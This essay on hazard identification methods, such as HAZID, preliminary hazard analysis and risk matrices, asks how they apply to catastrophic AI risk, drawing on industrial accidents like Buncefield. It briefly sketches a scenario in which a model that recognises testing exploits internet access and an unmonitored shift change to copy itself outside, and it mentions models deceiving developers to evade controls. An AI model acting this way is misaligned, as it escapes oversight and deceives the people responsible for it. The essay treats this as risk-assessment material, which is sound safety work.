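*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) models accidents as random events that occur at an average rate λ, each causing an average loss μ, so the expected loss per year is λ × μ. The probability level gives a range for λ, and the severity category gives a range for μ. Two hazards in the same cell may differ, but in practice the matrix makes them indistinguishable. This matters most in cell 1E, because category 1 has no upper limit on the loss and level E has no lower limit on the probability. The expected loss there can range from nearly zero to about 8,000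 lives a year, the figure for an accident that would kill all eight billion people.

The rating can hide improvements in the same way. Suppose the hardware limit makes the continental blackout a hundred times less likely. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 0.1, but the rating remains 1E, so a manager who judges controls by whether they change the rating would see no reason to pay for the limit.

The rating also affects who has to agree to the risk. Under 882E, representatives of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but not a Medium one. At Arnold, the Department of the Air Force treats the standard's Medium risks as Low, so a squadron commander or director can accept them and they need review only every three years. This would be a poor way to decide about a hazard that could kill millions, though it may be reasonable for a test centre whose worst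 accident would kill a limited number of people.

### A category above "catastrophic"

One fix is to add a severity category called "global" for accidents that could kill, say, a million people or more. The continental blackout would move into it, while the worker's death would stay in "catastrophic". The Department of Defense allows tailored scales and matrices if they are formally approved and derived from the standard ones.

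Several publications on AI risk have extended the top of the scale in similar ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, still uses "catastrophic" for the highest of its five levels but reserves it for more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence or comparable damage of other kinds. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) adds a "very high" category above "high" for events with more than one severe or catastrophic effect. This category is easy to apply without a death toll, but it covers events with very different numbers of effects.

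*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a six-level scale that runs from at least one death to at least 500 million. The thresholds above the first come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, which gives 21, 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. The steps get larger because the harm from AI may spread through society in stages. The largest possible death toll, the world population of about eight billion, is only about 16 times the threshold for the top level. If "global" started at a million deaths, the ratio would be about 8,000.

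Hazards in a new category still need ratings. If "global" and "improbable" still combine to give Medium, the continental blackout keeps the same priority under a new label. If every global hazard is rated High unless someone eliminates it, they all go to senior decision-makers, but the matrix no longer ranks them against each other.

Level E, "improbable", also needs attention because it covers very different risks. A one-in-two-million chance of ten million deaths means five expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means one hundredth of a death. Analysts can also reach level E by dividing a hazard into smaller pieces. A catastrophic accident with a probability of five in a million is above the usual limit for "improbable", so it would probably be rated Remote and therefore Serious. If ten causes contribute equally and the analyst rates each separately, each has a probability of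 one in two million and is rated only Medium. Arnold's format requires separate entries for many causes, so this could happen without intent to mislead. The Department of Defense had a safeguard against this in 1993, when it defined hazard probability as the aggregate probability of all the events that create a hazard.

Adding more levels would not provide the evidence to choose between them. The company would need about three million twenty-year periods without an accident, or 60 million years of operation, to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of an accident over twenty years is below one in a million. Engineers can sometimes estimate such a probability instead by testing components and calculating how they would fail together, but that requires a model of the system that a first pass does not provide.

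The 1977 advice to set early priorities by severity alone therefore seems safer for hazards in a "global" category than guessing their probability. The continental blackout would go to detailed analysis even if the first team thought it almost impossible. The drawback is that an imaginative team could fill the category with far-fetched accidents, and somebody would have to study each one before dismissing it.

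## What reviewers of risk methods say about using them for advanced AI

Few reviewers have discussed HAZID or preliminary hazard analysis as methods for assessing advanced AI. The most direct evaluation is two rows in an appendix to Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review of techniques from other industries. They wanted to make sure AI companies knew about methods that would be obvious to a risk manager elsewhere.

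### How the 2023 review chose its techniques

Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010, a 2019 international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques. They added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. These four fields did not include the offshore industry, where engineers developed HAZID. They found the additional techniques by searching guidelines and textbooks and consulting risk management experts. Their final list had more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

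They then shortened the list using four criteria. A technique had to work for risks to society as well as to a business, and it could not neglect rare, extreme events. They dropped methods for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if done badly. They also dropped many methods for assessing hardware, but advised companies to reconsider these if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure.

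From the rest, they chose ten techniques, favouring those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify future developments. They generally preferred qualitative methods, and where several were very similar, they kept one.

| Technique | Step | What the company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
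| Fishbone method | Identification | Works back from an undesired event by repeatedly asking why it might happen | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Analysis | Draws a map of how events influence each other | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Collects anonymous expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
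| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | Maps the causes and consequences of an event and the controls on each | Recommended |
| STPA | Analysis | Looks for unsafe control actions | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Gives staff standard questions for frequent decisions | Encouraged |
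| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

### Two rows in an appendix

Koessler and Schuett leave out HAZID because they consider it a "high-level technique" that "needs to be concretized through other techniques", such as brainstorming. They leave out preliminary hazard analysis because they consider it "relatively superficial" and say it "does not provide a very specific or structured approach". They don't mention a test in either method's row, or a case in which a team used the method and missed a hazard.

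The objection to HAZID depends mostly on how the term is defined. If it covers any workshop that identifies risks, the facilitator has to choose how to run it. But the 1992 procedure already includes guidewords, marked drawings and record sheets, so it hardly needs to be made concrete. "Relatively superficial" is harder to assess because the appendix doesn't name a technique for comparison. The United States military version of preliminary hazard analysis lists twenty topics for the analyst to consider. This provides some structure, but only evidence could show whether it is enough.

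Koessler and Schuett raise a more serious objection in the rows for HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA (an FMECA without the criticality ratings). They write that these methods "may be too simplistic" for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve complex interactions between events. They do not raise this objection to HAZID or preliminary hazard analysis.

The chosen and rejected techniques also overlap more than they appear to in the tables. Scenario analysis can consist of brainstorming and group discussion, causal mapping begins with brainstorming, and Koessler and Schuett included the fishbone method partly because it gives brainstorming a structure. They left out brainstorming itself because so many other techniques include it. They also recommend workshops with people from different parts of the company, whatever the technique, so a company that followed all their advice would hold many meetings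 similar to a HAZID.

It would also need a first list of risks. The fishbone method starts from a risk already chosen, and a taxonomy usually starts from risks already identified. Of the three identification techniques, only scenario analysis starts without such a list, but its users have to decide which trends to combine. A first-pass workshop could supply inputs for all three.

Leaving a technique out was therefore a judgement about priorities. Koessler and Schuett called the ten techniques they kept "by no means sufficient" and wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies as well.

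### Methods made for simpler systems

The two reviewers left out many hardware methods, drawing on Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. Khlaaf criticizes those methods for assuming that failures happen at random and at rates engineers can measure, as they do in hardware parts, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur until someone changes it.

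If two pumps each fail on 1 per cent of days, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on about one day in 10,000, so a spare pump is a good control. Two copies of a program with the same flaw will fail together whenever they receive the input that triggers it, so a spare copy adds almost no protection. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also concentrates on individual parts and can miss failures that arise only when parts interact. Machine learning makes the analysis harder still because, as Khlaaf points out, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

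None of this counts directly against HAZID or preliminary hazard analysis, since neither depends on failure rates for parts. Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E, the standard that contains the preliminary hazard analysis task, as a basis for AI risk assessment because it covers the whole system. But she considers other techniques, such as STPA or safety cases, necessary too for studying behaviour that emerges from complex interactions.

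Ziosi and colleagues discuss HAZID alongside HAZOP, FMEA and the fishbone method, without ranking them. They warn that frontier AI "can strain" methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems, and they leave two problems open. The first is how to cover a model's tools and access, how a company deploys it and how people interact with it, which they class as a shortcoming in how organisations apply existing methods. The second is how to find complex interactions and unknown risks, which they class as a misfit with traditional risk management. A HAZID leader could deal with much of the first problem by adding guidewords such as "new tool" or "user trusts a wrong answer", but it is hard to think of a guideword for the second.

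Together, these reviews contain the parts of an argument that HAZID and preliminary hazard analysis are too superficial, although none of them makes that argument in full. A team without a fixed way of searching for hazards cannot know when it has finished. It relies on experience, which is scarce for advanced AI. It names hazards without tracing how they lead to a catastrophe, considers them one at a time, and can only guess how likely they are. A company that used such a study of hazards as its main assessment would probably miss or misjudge some of the worst risks.

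### Searching without a fixed route

A HAZOP team that checks 40 parts for 7 deviations each has 280 questions, and it can count how many it has answered. A HAZID team works through its guidewords, but it ends the discussion of each one when nobody has more to add. This difference follows from how the methods work, but evidence is needed to show whether the HAZOP team finds more of the serious hazards, because it can answer all 280 questions and still miss a hazard that none of them covers.

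Khlaaf raised this problem about a hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex that she and other researchers did in 2022. A year later, she judged its listed hazard sources, such as "application" and "system design", "too general to derive a systematic approach". She proposes using an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow.

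For AI, Khlaaf divides those conditions into five categories and asks assessors to consider the hazards that could arise from combinations of them. Once a company has chosen one application, such as health care, her basic lists contain:

- 8 kinds of people involved, such as end users and data owners
- 6 places where harm could arise, such as training data and interfaces
- 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability
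- 7 kinds of asset, such as computing power and money

Choosing one item from each list gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. Assessing each for one minute would take about 106 hours, close to the 120 hours of meetings at the top of the typical range for a HAZID in 1992. Assessors could skip many combinations, but deciding which ones to skip would again take judgement. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each of the 17 application areas in which a company intends to deploy its model.

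This is a sensible way to examine a medical chatbot, but it works less well for dangers that do not arise from a particular application. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that copies itself during training, before the company has deployed it. STPA analysts also have to draw a system boundary early, and they can include only parts over which the organisation has some control. A rival company's decision to skip safety tests would normally fall outside that boundary. A HAZID leader can raise both dangers at the start of the workshop.

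Broad scope is useful while nobody knows where the boundary should be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases for frontier AI, says it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. A fixed grid would be premature if its designers do not yet know what belongs in the rows. But a broad scope leaves less time for each subject, and a team that covers everything from bioweapons to stock markets in three days will not examine any of them in depth.

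### Experience that nobody has

The leader of an offshore HAZID can invite someone who has run similar platforms for twenty years, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe. Biologists, security specialists and machine learning researchers each know part of the problem, and a team that lacks any one of these specialties may not notice what is missing.

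A workshop's results depend on who takes part. Evidence is needed on how much participants' backgrounds change the results, for instance from several teams studying the same AI system separately. Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario analysis but note that it has the same weakness, since its results depend largely on participants' knowledge and expertise.

Reviewers repeat the advice in IEC 31010 to use several techniques and include a variety of viewpoints when an issue is novel and complex and people have little experience with it. This supports using a first pass as one source among several. The reviewers also warn that using any technique without the right training or knowledge may create a false sense of security. A HAZID could easily do this, because a list of 100 hazards looks thorough to a manager who has no way of knowing what is missing.

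### From a hazard to a catastrophe

A hazard list might include the entry "model helps a user make a pathogen". To decide which controls would work, a company has to know how this would happen: who the user is, which steps they could not manage alone, where they would get equipment, and who might notice them. A preliminary hazard analysis has columns for causes and effects, but they rarely have room for a sequence of ten events.

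The usual reply is that a first pass is not meant to trace the whole causal path. Crawley describes a concept-stage study, done well before a company approves a project, to find any "show stoppers" so serious that the company should not continue. The team may not need the whole path to make this decision. If it finds that a proposed model could help someone start a pandemic, and nobody can suggest a credible control, that is already a reason not to train the model.

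A thorough HAZID also describes the sequence of events that could lead to each accident, so the objection applies mainly to short workshops that produce only a list of headings.

However, treating these workshops as a first pass works only if somebody does the later analysis, as offshore operators in Australia must. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but did not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. If a company does no further analysis, the first pass becomes its main assessment, even if it was not meant to be.

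### Combinations of hazards

A list of 30 hazards contains 435 possible pairs, 4,060 possible groups of three and 27,405 possible groups of four. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 36 hours, as long as the shortest typical HAZID of 1992. The groups of three would take another 338 hours, almost three times as long as the longest typical one.

One of the groups of three might contain these hazards:

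- The model can tell when researchers are testing it.
- The model has internet access for a routine task.
- Nobody watches the model while one shift hands over to the next.

A company might tolerate any one of these three hazards, but together they could allow a model that behaved well in every test to copy itself to an outside computer before anyone noticed. A team that rated the hazards on separate rows could give each a low priority and never discuss this possibility.

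There are too many combinations of hazards for any team to discuss them all, but a team may still find the dangerous ones. Most hazards are unrelated to each other, and people who understand the system can skip those combinations quickly. How often they skip a dangerous one by mistake would have to be measured.

HAZID can also consider combinations of failures, although it has been criticized for ignoring them. Crawley and colleagues presented this as one of its advantages, because a HAZID team could consider several failures at once, whereas a HAZOP team considered only one or two. The criticism is fairer when applied to preliminary hazard analysis, where each hazard has a separate row in the worksheet, so the analyst needs some other reason to compare them.

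The offshore teams had an advantage that AI teams lack. They worked from layout drawings, and because a fire on a platform mainly threatens whatever is near it, they could use the drawings to rule out many combinations quickly. A model with internet access is in effect next to every other computer on the network. An AI team would need a different kind of map, showing which systems a model can reach, who can stop it, and which safeguards depend on the same people or software.

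Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that two of the recommended techniques, the fishbone method and bow tie analysis, also fail to deal with interactions such as feedback loops. They suggest causal mapping to make up for this in the fishbone method. A company could just as well draw a causal map after a HAZID. The map might show that pressure from competitors leads the company to shorten its tests, which lets it release models sooner and puts more pressure on the competitors.

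Cross-impact analysis deals with interactions directly, but it requires many estimates. For 30 events, each expert would estimate the likelihood of each event on its own, then make 870 more estimates of how likely each event would be if a particular one of the others had happened. These 900 estimates cover only the influence of one event on another, so they would not directly reveal a danger that appears only when three events happen together. Koessler and Schuett could find no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy.

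### Likelihoods that nobody can measure

Doubtful likelihood estimates are a reason to distrust the ratings in a preliminary hazard analysis, but little reason to doubt its ability to find hazards. They are no objection to a HAZID that leaves the ratings for later. The problem also affects risk matrices, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend. Khlaaf's worksheet has a column for a combined risk code such as "2B", in which the letter stands for likelihood, although she calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem and does not attempt to solve it.

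Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company can reduce the damage from poor estimates by giving severity more weight than likelihood. A "global" risk could then receive the highest priority even at the third-highest level of likelihood, while a "major" risk would receive only the second-highest priority even at the highest likelihood.

They would also let a company rate vulnerability instead of likelihood, as high, medium or low, based on how good its controls are and how fast the harm would develop. For the model that might copy itself, the team would ask whether anything would stop the model, rather than guess how often this happens. Engineers could test part of the answer by trying to get a harmless program out of the same computers.

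Vulnerability ratings could easily replace the probability column in a preliminary hazard analysis. They would still require judgement, because many controls for frontier AI are recent and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, evidence of how well they work is severely limited. A company can at least collect more of that evidence before a catastrophe, whereas it cannot collect evidence of how frequently an event occurs if it has never happened.

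## Accident records as a source of hazards

Analysts draw on past accidents in a first-pass study when they use guidewords, many of which come from earlier accidents, and when they review the records of similar systems for a preliminary hazard list. They can also search an accident database, such as ARIA, maintained by the French environment ministry, or the British database MHIDAS.

Accident records work well as a source of hazards for familiar plant. Petrol evaporates in much the same way in England and New Jersey, and companies store it in similar tanks, so an accident at one depot shows what could happen at others. The analyst also knows what to search for. Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *DyPASI Methodology*, searched for accidents at petrol depots using a few terms, such as "oil depot", "tank" and "gasoline", which described the technology well enough. Judith Hackitt,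 then chair of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), went further and said there were no new accidents, only "old accidents repeated by new people". Goff and Holroyd (2017) quote her remark with approval in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*.

If she was right, a team that knew the accident records would miss very few hazards. But someone has to bring the lessons from those records into the workshop, and nobody did this at one English fuel depot.

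### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, at about 550 cubic metres an hour. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reconstructed the night in its initial report of July 2006. At about 3 a.m. the tank's level gauge stopped moving, although the tank was still filling. A separate switch should have cut off the supply when the tank was full, but the evidence suggests that it also failed. Petrol began to pour over the top at about 5.20. At that flow rate, at least 375 cubic metres would have escaped by the first explosion at 6.01.

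The falling petrol struck a plate and a girder on the side of the tank and broke into droplets, which evaporated quickly and mixed with the air. The resulting cloud, which was heavier than air, filled the bund (the walled area around the tanks that holds spilled liquid), flowed over the wall and spread to the car parks of neighbouring offices. It exploded early on a Sunday morning, when the offices were almost empty. The explosions and fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks. Marsh (2026), in *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled*, a summary for a database of lessons from accidents, reports 43 people injured, no deaths and a cost of £894 million.

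Safety planning at fuel depots like Buncefield had assumed that escaped fuel would form a pool and burn inside the bund. The worst case anyone had assessed at Buncefield was a fire in a single tank, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007). Planners did not consider a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank credible. Regulators and operators had considered a cloud at the gantry where road tankers load, but judged it less dangerous to neighbours than a large pool fire.

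That judgement was consistent with the science of the time. A method then in use would have predicted a blast pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks, enough to break windows and cause minor structural damage. The Board estimated the actual pressure at 700 to 1,000 millibars. Unreinforced buildings do not survive pressures above 700 millibars.

A HAZID team that had listed "vapour cloud from an overfilled tank" might therefore still have ranked it below a pool fire. The entry would have been useful even with the wrong rating, because someone would have had to ask what prevented an overfill and what would happen if the cloud drifted. The pumphouse that supplied firefighting water to the whole site stood next to the bund and downhill from it. Vapour probably entered the pumphouse and exploded there, which left the site without its firefighting system just before the largest fire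 in its history.

### The earlier accidents

Explosions like the one at Buncefield had happened before, and the investigation's initial report listed seven earlier explosions of petrol vapour. The investigators had at first accepted what seemed to be the common view among British experts and the industry, that nothing like it had happened before. They soon learned otherwise, as Lord Newton, the chairman, explained in a note to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007.

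| Place and year | How the petrol escaped | What the investigators knew about the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, United States, 1962 | Severe leak from a tank | Almost no wind; ignition near a highway |
| Baytown, United States, 1977 | Overfilled ship | Few details; obstacles likely |
| Newark, United States, 1983 | Overfilled tank | Slight wind; ignition 300 metres away; high pressure |
| Naples, Italy, 1985 | Overfilled tank | 700 tonnes escaped; low wind; many obstacles |
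| St Herblain, France, 1991 | Leak from a transfer line | Almost no wind; ignition in a car park; high pressure |
| Jacksonville, United States, 1993 | Overfilled tank | About 132 tonnes escaped; high pressure |
| Laem Chabang, Thailand, 1999 | Overfilled tank | Few obstacles; high pressure |

The Board drew cautious conclusions from these cases. Pipes and parked vehicles stir up the gas as a flame passes, which makes it burn faster and raises the pressure. Buncefield seemed to have few such obstacles, so the accidents at Baytown, Naples and St Herblain might not be relevant, and the other four might be only superficially similar. Nobody appeared to have investigated any of the seven thoroughly.

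Those doubts concern the strength of the blast, not the simpler lesson that a large petrol spill in still air can form a cloud that drifts and explodes. Four of the seven clouds came from overfilled storage tanks. An analyst preparing a safety report in 2004 could have found this information, since the sources for the list include papers published in 1993, 1995 and 1999.

HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, a later study with United States regulators, concluded that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in very light wind or none, as at Buncefield. Yet according to HSE's *Vapour cloud formation*, researchers had paid little attention to overfilled tanks before Buncefield. The lack of research and the belief that the hazard was not credible probably reinforced each other.

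### DyPASI

Another case like Buncefield occurred in 2001, when ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed 30 people. The worst event in the factory's safety report was a fire in the stored material, although ammonium nitrate had exploded at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City and Brest in 1947. Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios*, blamed such omissions partly on hazard identification methods that leave out the events that seem least likely.

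Some of the same researchers developed DyPASI, the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification, to bring overlooked accidents back into a study. It extends the bow tie diagram and has five steps:

1. The analysts draw an ordinary bow tie for the plant. For a petrol tank, it might show a large leak in the middle and a pool fire among the consequences.
2. They search accident databases and research papers for hazards that the diagram leaves out, using words for the site, the process, the equipment and the substance.
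3. They judge how relevant each record is and rate its severity on a five-level scale, from "near miss" to "disaster".
4. They turn each overlooked accident into a chain of causes and consequences and add it to the diagram. For the petrol tank, they added the break-up of falling liquid into droplets.
5. They mark the controls by colour: green if a control worked in past accidents, orange if it failed at least once, and red if it is a new proposal.

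The third step matters most for rare disasters. For petrol tanks, Paltrinieri and colleagues found 10 records of vapour cloud explosions, 30 of fires and other explosions, 27 of ruptures, leaks, spills and overfills, 6 of natural events such as earthquakes and 6 of deliberate attacks. Vapour cloud explosions made up only about an eighth of the 79 records, so ranking by frequency would have put them well below ordinary fires, but they ranked first by severity. Natural events ranked second because an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the storage tanks at the Sendai refinery in Japan in 2011. An earthquake had already damaged tanks there in 1978.

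DyPASI would probably have added the right entry to Buncefield's safety report, but this judgement relies on hindsight. The researchers chose their search terms knowing which accident they were looking for, and their list of similar events includes explosions in India and Puerto Rico in 2009, after Buncefield. They did not report a case in which DyPASI identified a hazard that earlier studies of the same plant had missed and that later caused an accident.

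DyPASI also depends on existing records of the hazard. In *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) distinguish "unknown knowns", which somebody has recorded but the team has overlooked, from "unknown unknowns", which have no record. They describe DyPASI, which addresses the unknown knowns, as mainly reactive. For unknown unknowns, they propose monitoring the organisation itself, with indicators such as the share of past accidents, both its own and other companies', that it considered in its last safety report review.

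The line between the two groups depends on how widely analysts search. Carbon capture plants had little operating history when the researchers applied DyPASI to them, so they looked for accidents involving carbon dioxide elsewhere. They found 62 incidents involving fire suppression systems and several natural releases, including the one at Lake Nyos in Cameroon in 1986. The comparison is reasonable because carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can suffocate people whether it comes from a lake or a pipeline. When a technology has no comparable history, the team has to rely on forecasts.

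### Hazards that build up slowly

A search for past accidents is less useful when the hazard consists of many small changes. On the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, fuel leaks increased fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year. Nobody analysed the trend, because people had come to see leaks as inevitable on a large old aircraft. In September 2006 one Nimrod caught fire after mid-air refuelling and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people.

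Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) say in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* that an ordinary HAZID may miss creeping change because no single step is big enough to prompt a review, there is often no paperwork, and each minor deviation looks insignificant when the team considers it separately. They add that conventional studies concentrate on obviously major hazards.

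The Creeping Change HAZID is a faster workshop that looks specifically for such changes. Its guidewords cover equipment, processes, the workforce and organisation, and ageing. Some hazards, such as the retirement of the only person who understands a system, are hard to reduce to a single word and needed open questions instead. The method supplements the ordinary HAZID. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* recommends it as one of the studies companies use to review a plant regularly.

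Goff and Holroyd tested the method at three sites belonging to the energy company Centrica, spending one day at each. The team at a gas-fired power station spent the morning on the whole site and the afternoon on one ageing piece of equipment. The team at an onshore gas terminal studied a single module. The third team covered an entire offshore gas storage facility.

The teams found a safety study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another job. They also found a new design that no human factors specialist had worked on, engineering drawings that were hard to keep up to date, and a procedure without rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. The workshop found fewer problems at the gas terminal, which had recently updated its HAZOP, but some of them came from changes the site had made to solve earlier problems.

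Most of these are weaknesses in how the company ran its plants. They could contribute to many accidents, but the published examples do not describe a particular accident. Goff and Holroyd did not report the number of findings or compare the workshops with an ordinary HAZID at the same sites, so it is hard to know how much the new guidewords contributed. A group of experienced people with a day set aside might have found the stalled study without them.

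Two practical lessons seem more secure. The first is that rating severity and frequency added little, so the researchers stopped doing it after the first two pilots. The second is that it was worth the effort to get people who worked on the plant every day to attend. Only one offshore worker could come to the third workshop, for one afternoon, and he contributed a great deal that the others could not have known.

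Holroyd and colleagues later adapted the method with the energy company E.ON, which plans to repeat it every five years. The pilot workshop covered only changes from the previous five years, because participants could remember those reliably. It also left out changes that the company had formally approved, on the assumption that their risks were already managed. Leaving them out saves time but weakens the method, because approved changes can still be dangerous in combination. The reported benefits, such as better communication between departments, are the developers' own assessment.

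### What a clean record proves

People get used to slow changes partly because nothing bad happens for a long time. At BP's refinery in Texas City, the company had for 30 years put trailers for maintenance workers close to hazardous equipment during shutdowns, and nobody had questioned it. In 2005 an overfilled distillation column released a cloud of vapour that exploded and killed 15 people, and the location of the trailers increased the death toll.

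Thirty years without an accident sounds reassuring, but it proves little. Suppose that an accident has the same probability *p* every year and that the years are independent. The chance of one clean year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that the record does not rule out with 95 per cent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

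*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Years without an accident | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Thirty years without a disaster cannot exclude a 9 per cent chance of one next year, a risk no refinery operator would knowingly accept. That figure is an upper bound, and the true probability may be far lower.

Companies can learn more by pooling their records. If 1,000 similar depots had each operated for 30 years without a vapour cloud explosion, the bound would fall to about 1 in 10,000 per depot each year. In fact, Paltrinieri and colleagues report that such explosions had occurred at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. A single depot would probably never have had one, so its own record would have been reassuring despite the explosions elsewhere.

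Near misses provide even more information. In the ten years before the Texas City disaster, the unit that exploded had released vapour clouds at least six times. A list of fatal accidents would have omitted these releases, but they showed that most of the accident sequence was already happening regularly and that only ignition was missing.

Advanced AI systems break both assumptions behind the formula. Developers replace their models within months and give each new one more abilities and access, so the probability of an accident does not stay the same. If it doubled every year, five years without an accident would give an upper bound of about 87 per cent for the latest year, compared with 45 per cent at constant risk. If only the newest model matters and it has been in use for six months without an accident, the bound is 99.75 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

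Millions of people use AI models every day, so developers could argue that they have far more experience to draw on than a few calendar years would suggest. This use is good evidence about how models handle common requests, but copies of a model share its flaws, so they do not provide independent trials. Everyday conversations also do not test what a model would do in circumstances that have not arisen yet, such as unsupervised control of a power grid.

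### AI incident databases

AI has its own accident records. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects events in which people allege that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find incidents in the news. It separately counts "AI hazards", which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. These are closer to near misses than to hazards in the sense used here.

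These collections are a good source of hazards for products already in wide use. A team planning a customer service chatbot can look up cases of chatbots giving false or harmful advice, much as a depot operator can look up cases of overfilled tanks. The collections also contain many cases of fraud with imitated voices and faces, because victims complain and journalists write about them.

The counts are much less useful for measuring risk. An incident may be one misleading video or a fault that affected thousands of people. If the number doubles in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or newspapers may be reporting more of the incidents. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how often people used each system without harm, which the databases do not record.

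News reports also leave out much of what a hazard analyst needs. The Buncefield investigators knew roughly how much petrol had escaped at Newark 22 years earlier and how far away it had ignited, but a reporter writing about an AI incident may not know which version of the model was involved, what instructions the company had given it or which tools it could use. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework so that different organisations would record comparable details, but outside organisations still can't record details that only the developer has.

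AI incident reporting is largely voluntary. By contrast, British regulators were legally required to notify the European Commission of the Buncefield explosion, and they sent a report for its accident database within three months. Some AI developers now have a comparable duty under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Most categories of critical safety incident apply only after someone has been hurt, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so a HAZID leader at another company would have to rely on anonymised summaries.

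Many near misses are therefore reported only if whoever discovers them chooses to. Some become public, as when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026, but others may remain in a company's internal messages. Harms spread across many people can also go unnoticed. If thousands of people each receive slightly worse advice from the same model, there may be no single event to report.

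DyPASI would also be hard to apply to frontier AI because an AI product's abilities can change greatly between versions. DyPASI's users judge whether an old accident is relevant by comparing substances and equipment, and a substance such as petrol keeps the same flash point. A 2023 chatbot incident may be a poor guide to the hazards of an agent that can write and run its own programs, even if both have the same brand name. The analyst could instead search by ability and access, with terms such as "can send email" or "can change its own code". This would at least show which incidents might recur in a more capable system.

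## Expert foresight as a source of hazards

When a technology has no accidents to learn from, a hazard team has to rely on people who can imagine them. Experts have sometimes done this remarkably well, but not every warning succeeds. For each case, it helps to ask whether anyone noticed the hazard, whether they analysed it correctly, and whether anyone acted on it. HAZID workshops and preliminary hazard analysis are mainly meant for noticing hazards.

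### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

In 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains that people feared the heat would make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium. That would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He thought accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking it.

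Before they tested the first bomb in July 1945, physicists had satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The best-known calculation is in report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. Hackaday places the report about six months before the test, but Inside Science correctly dates it to 1946.

The three physicists concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. They compared the energy that a region of hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation:

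safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that every close collision would cause a reaction. Even with that assumption, the losses always exceeded the gains, although the factor fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In a larger volume, the escaping radiation would also take energy from the hot electrons, which would cool the air faster.

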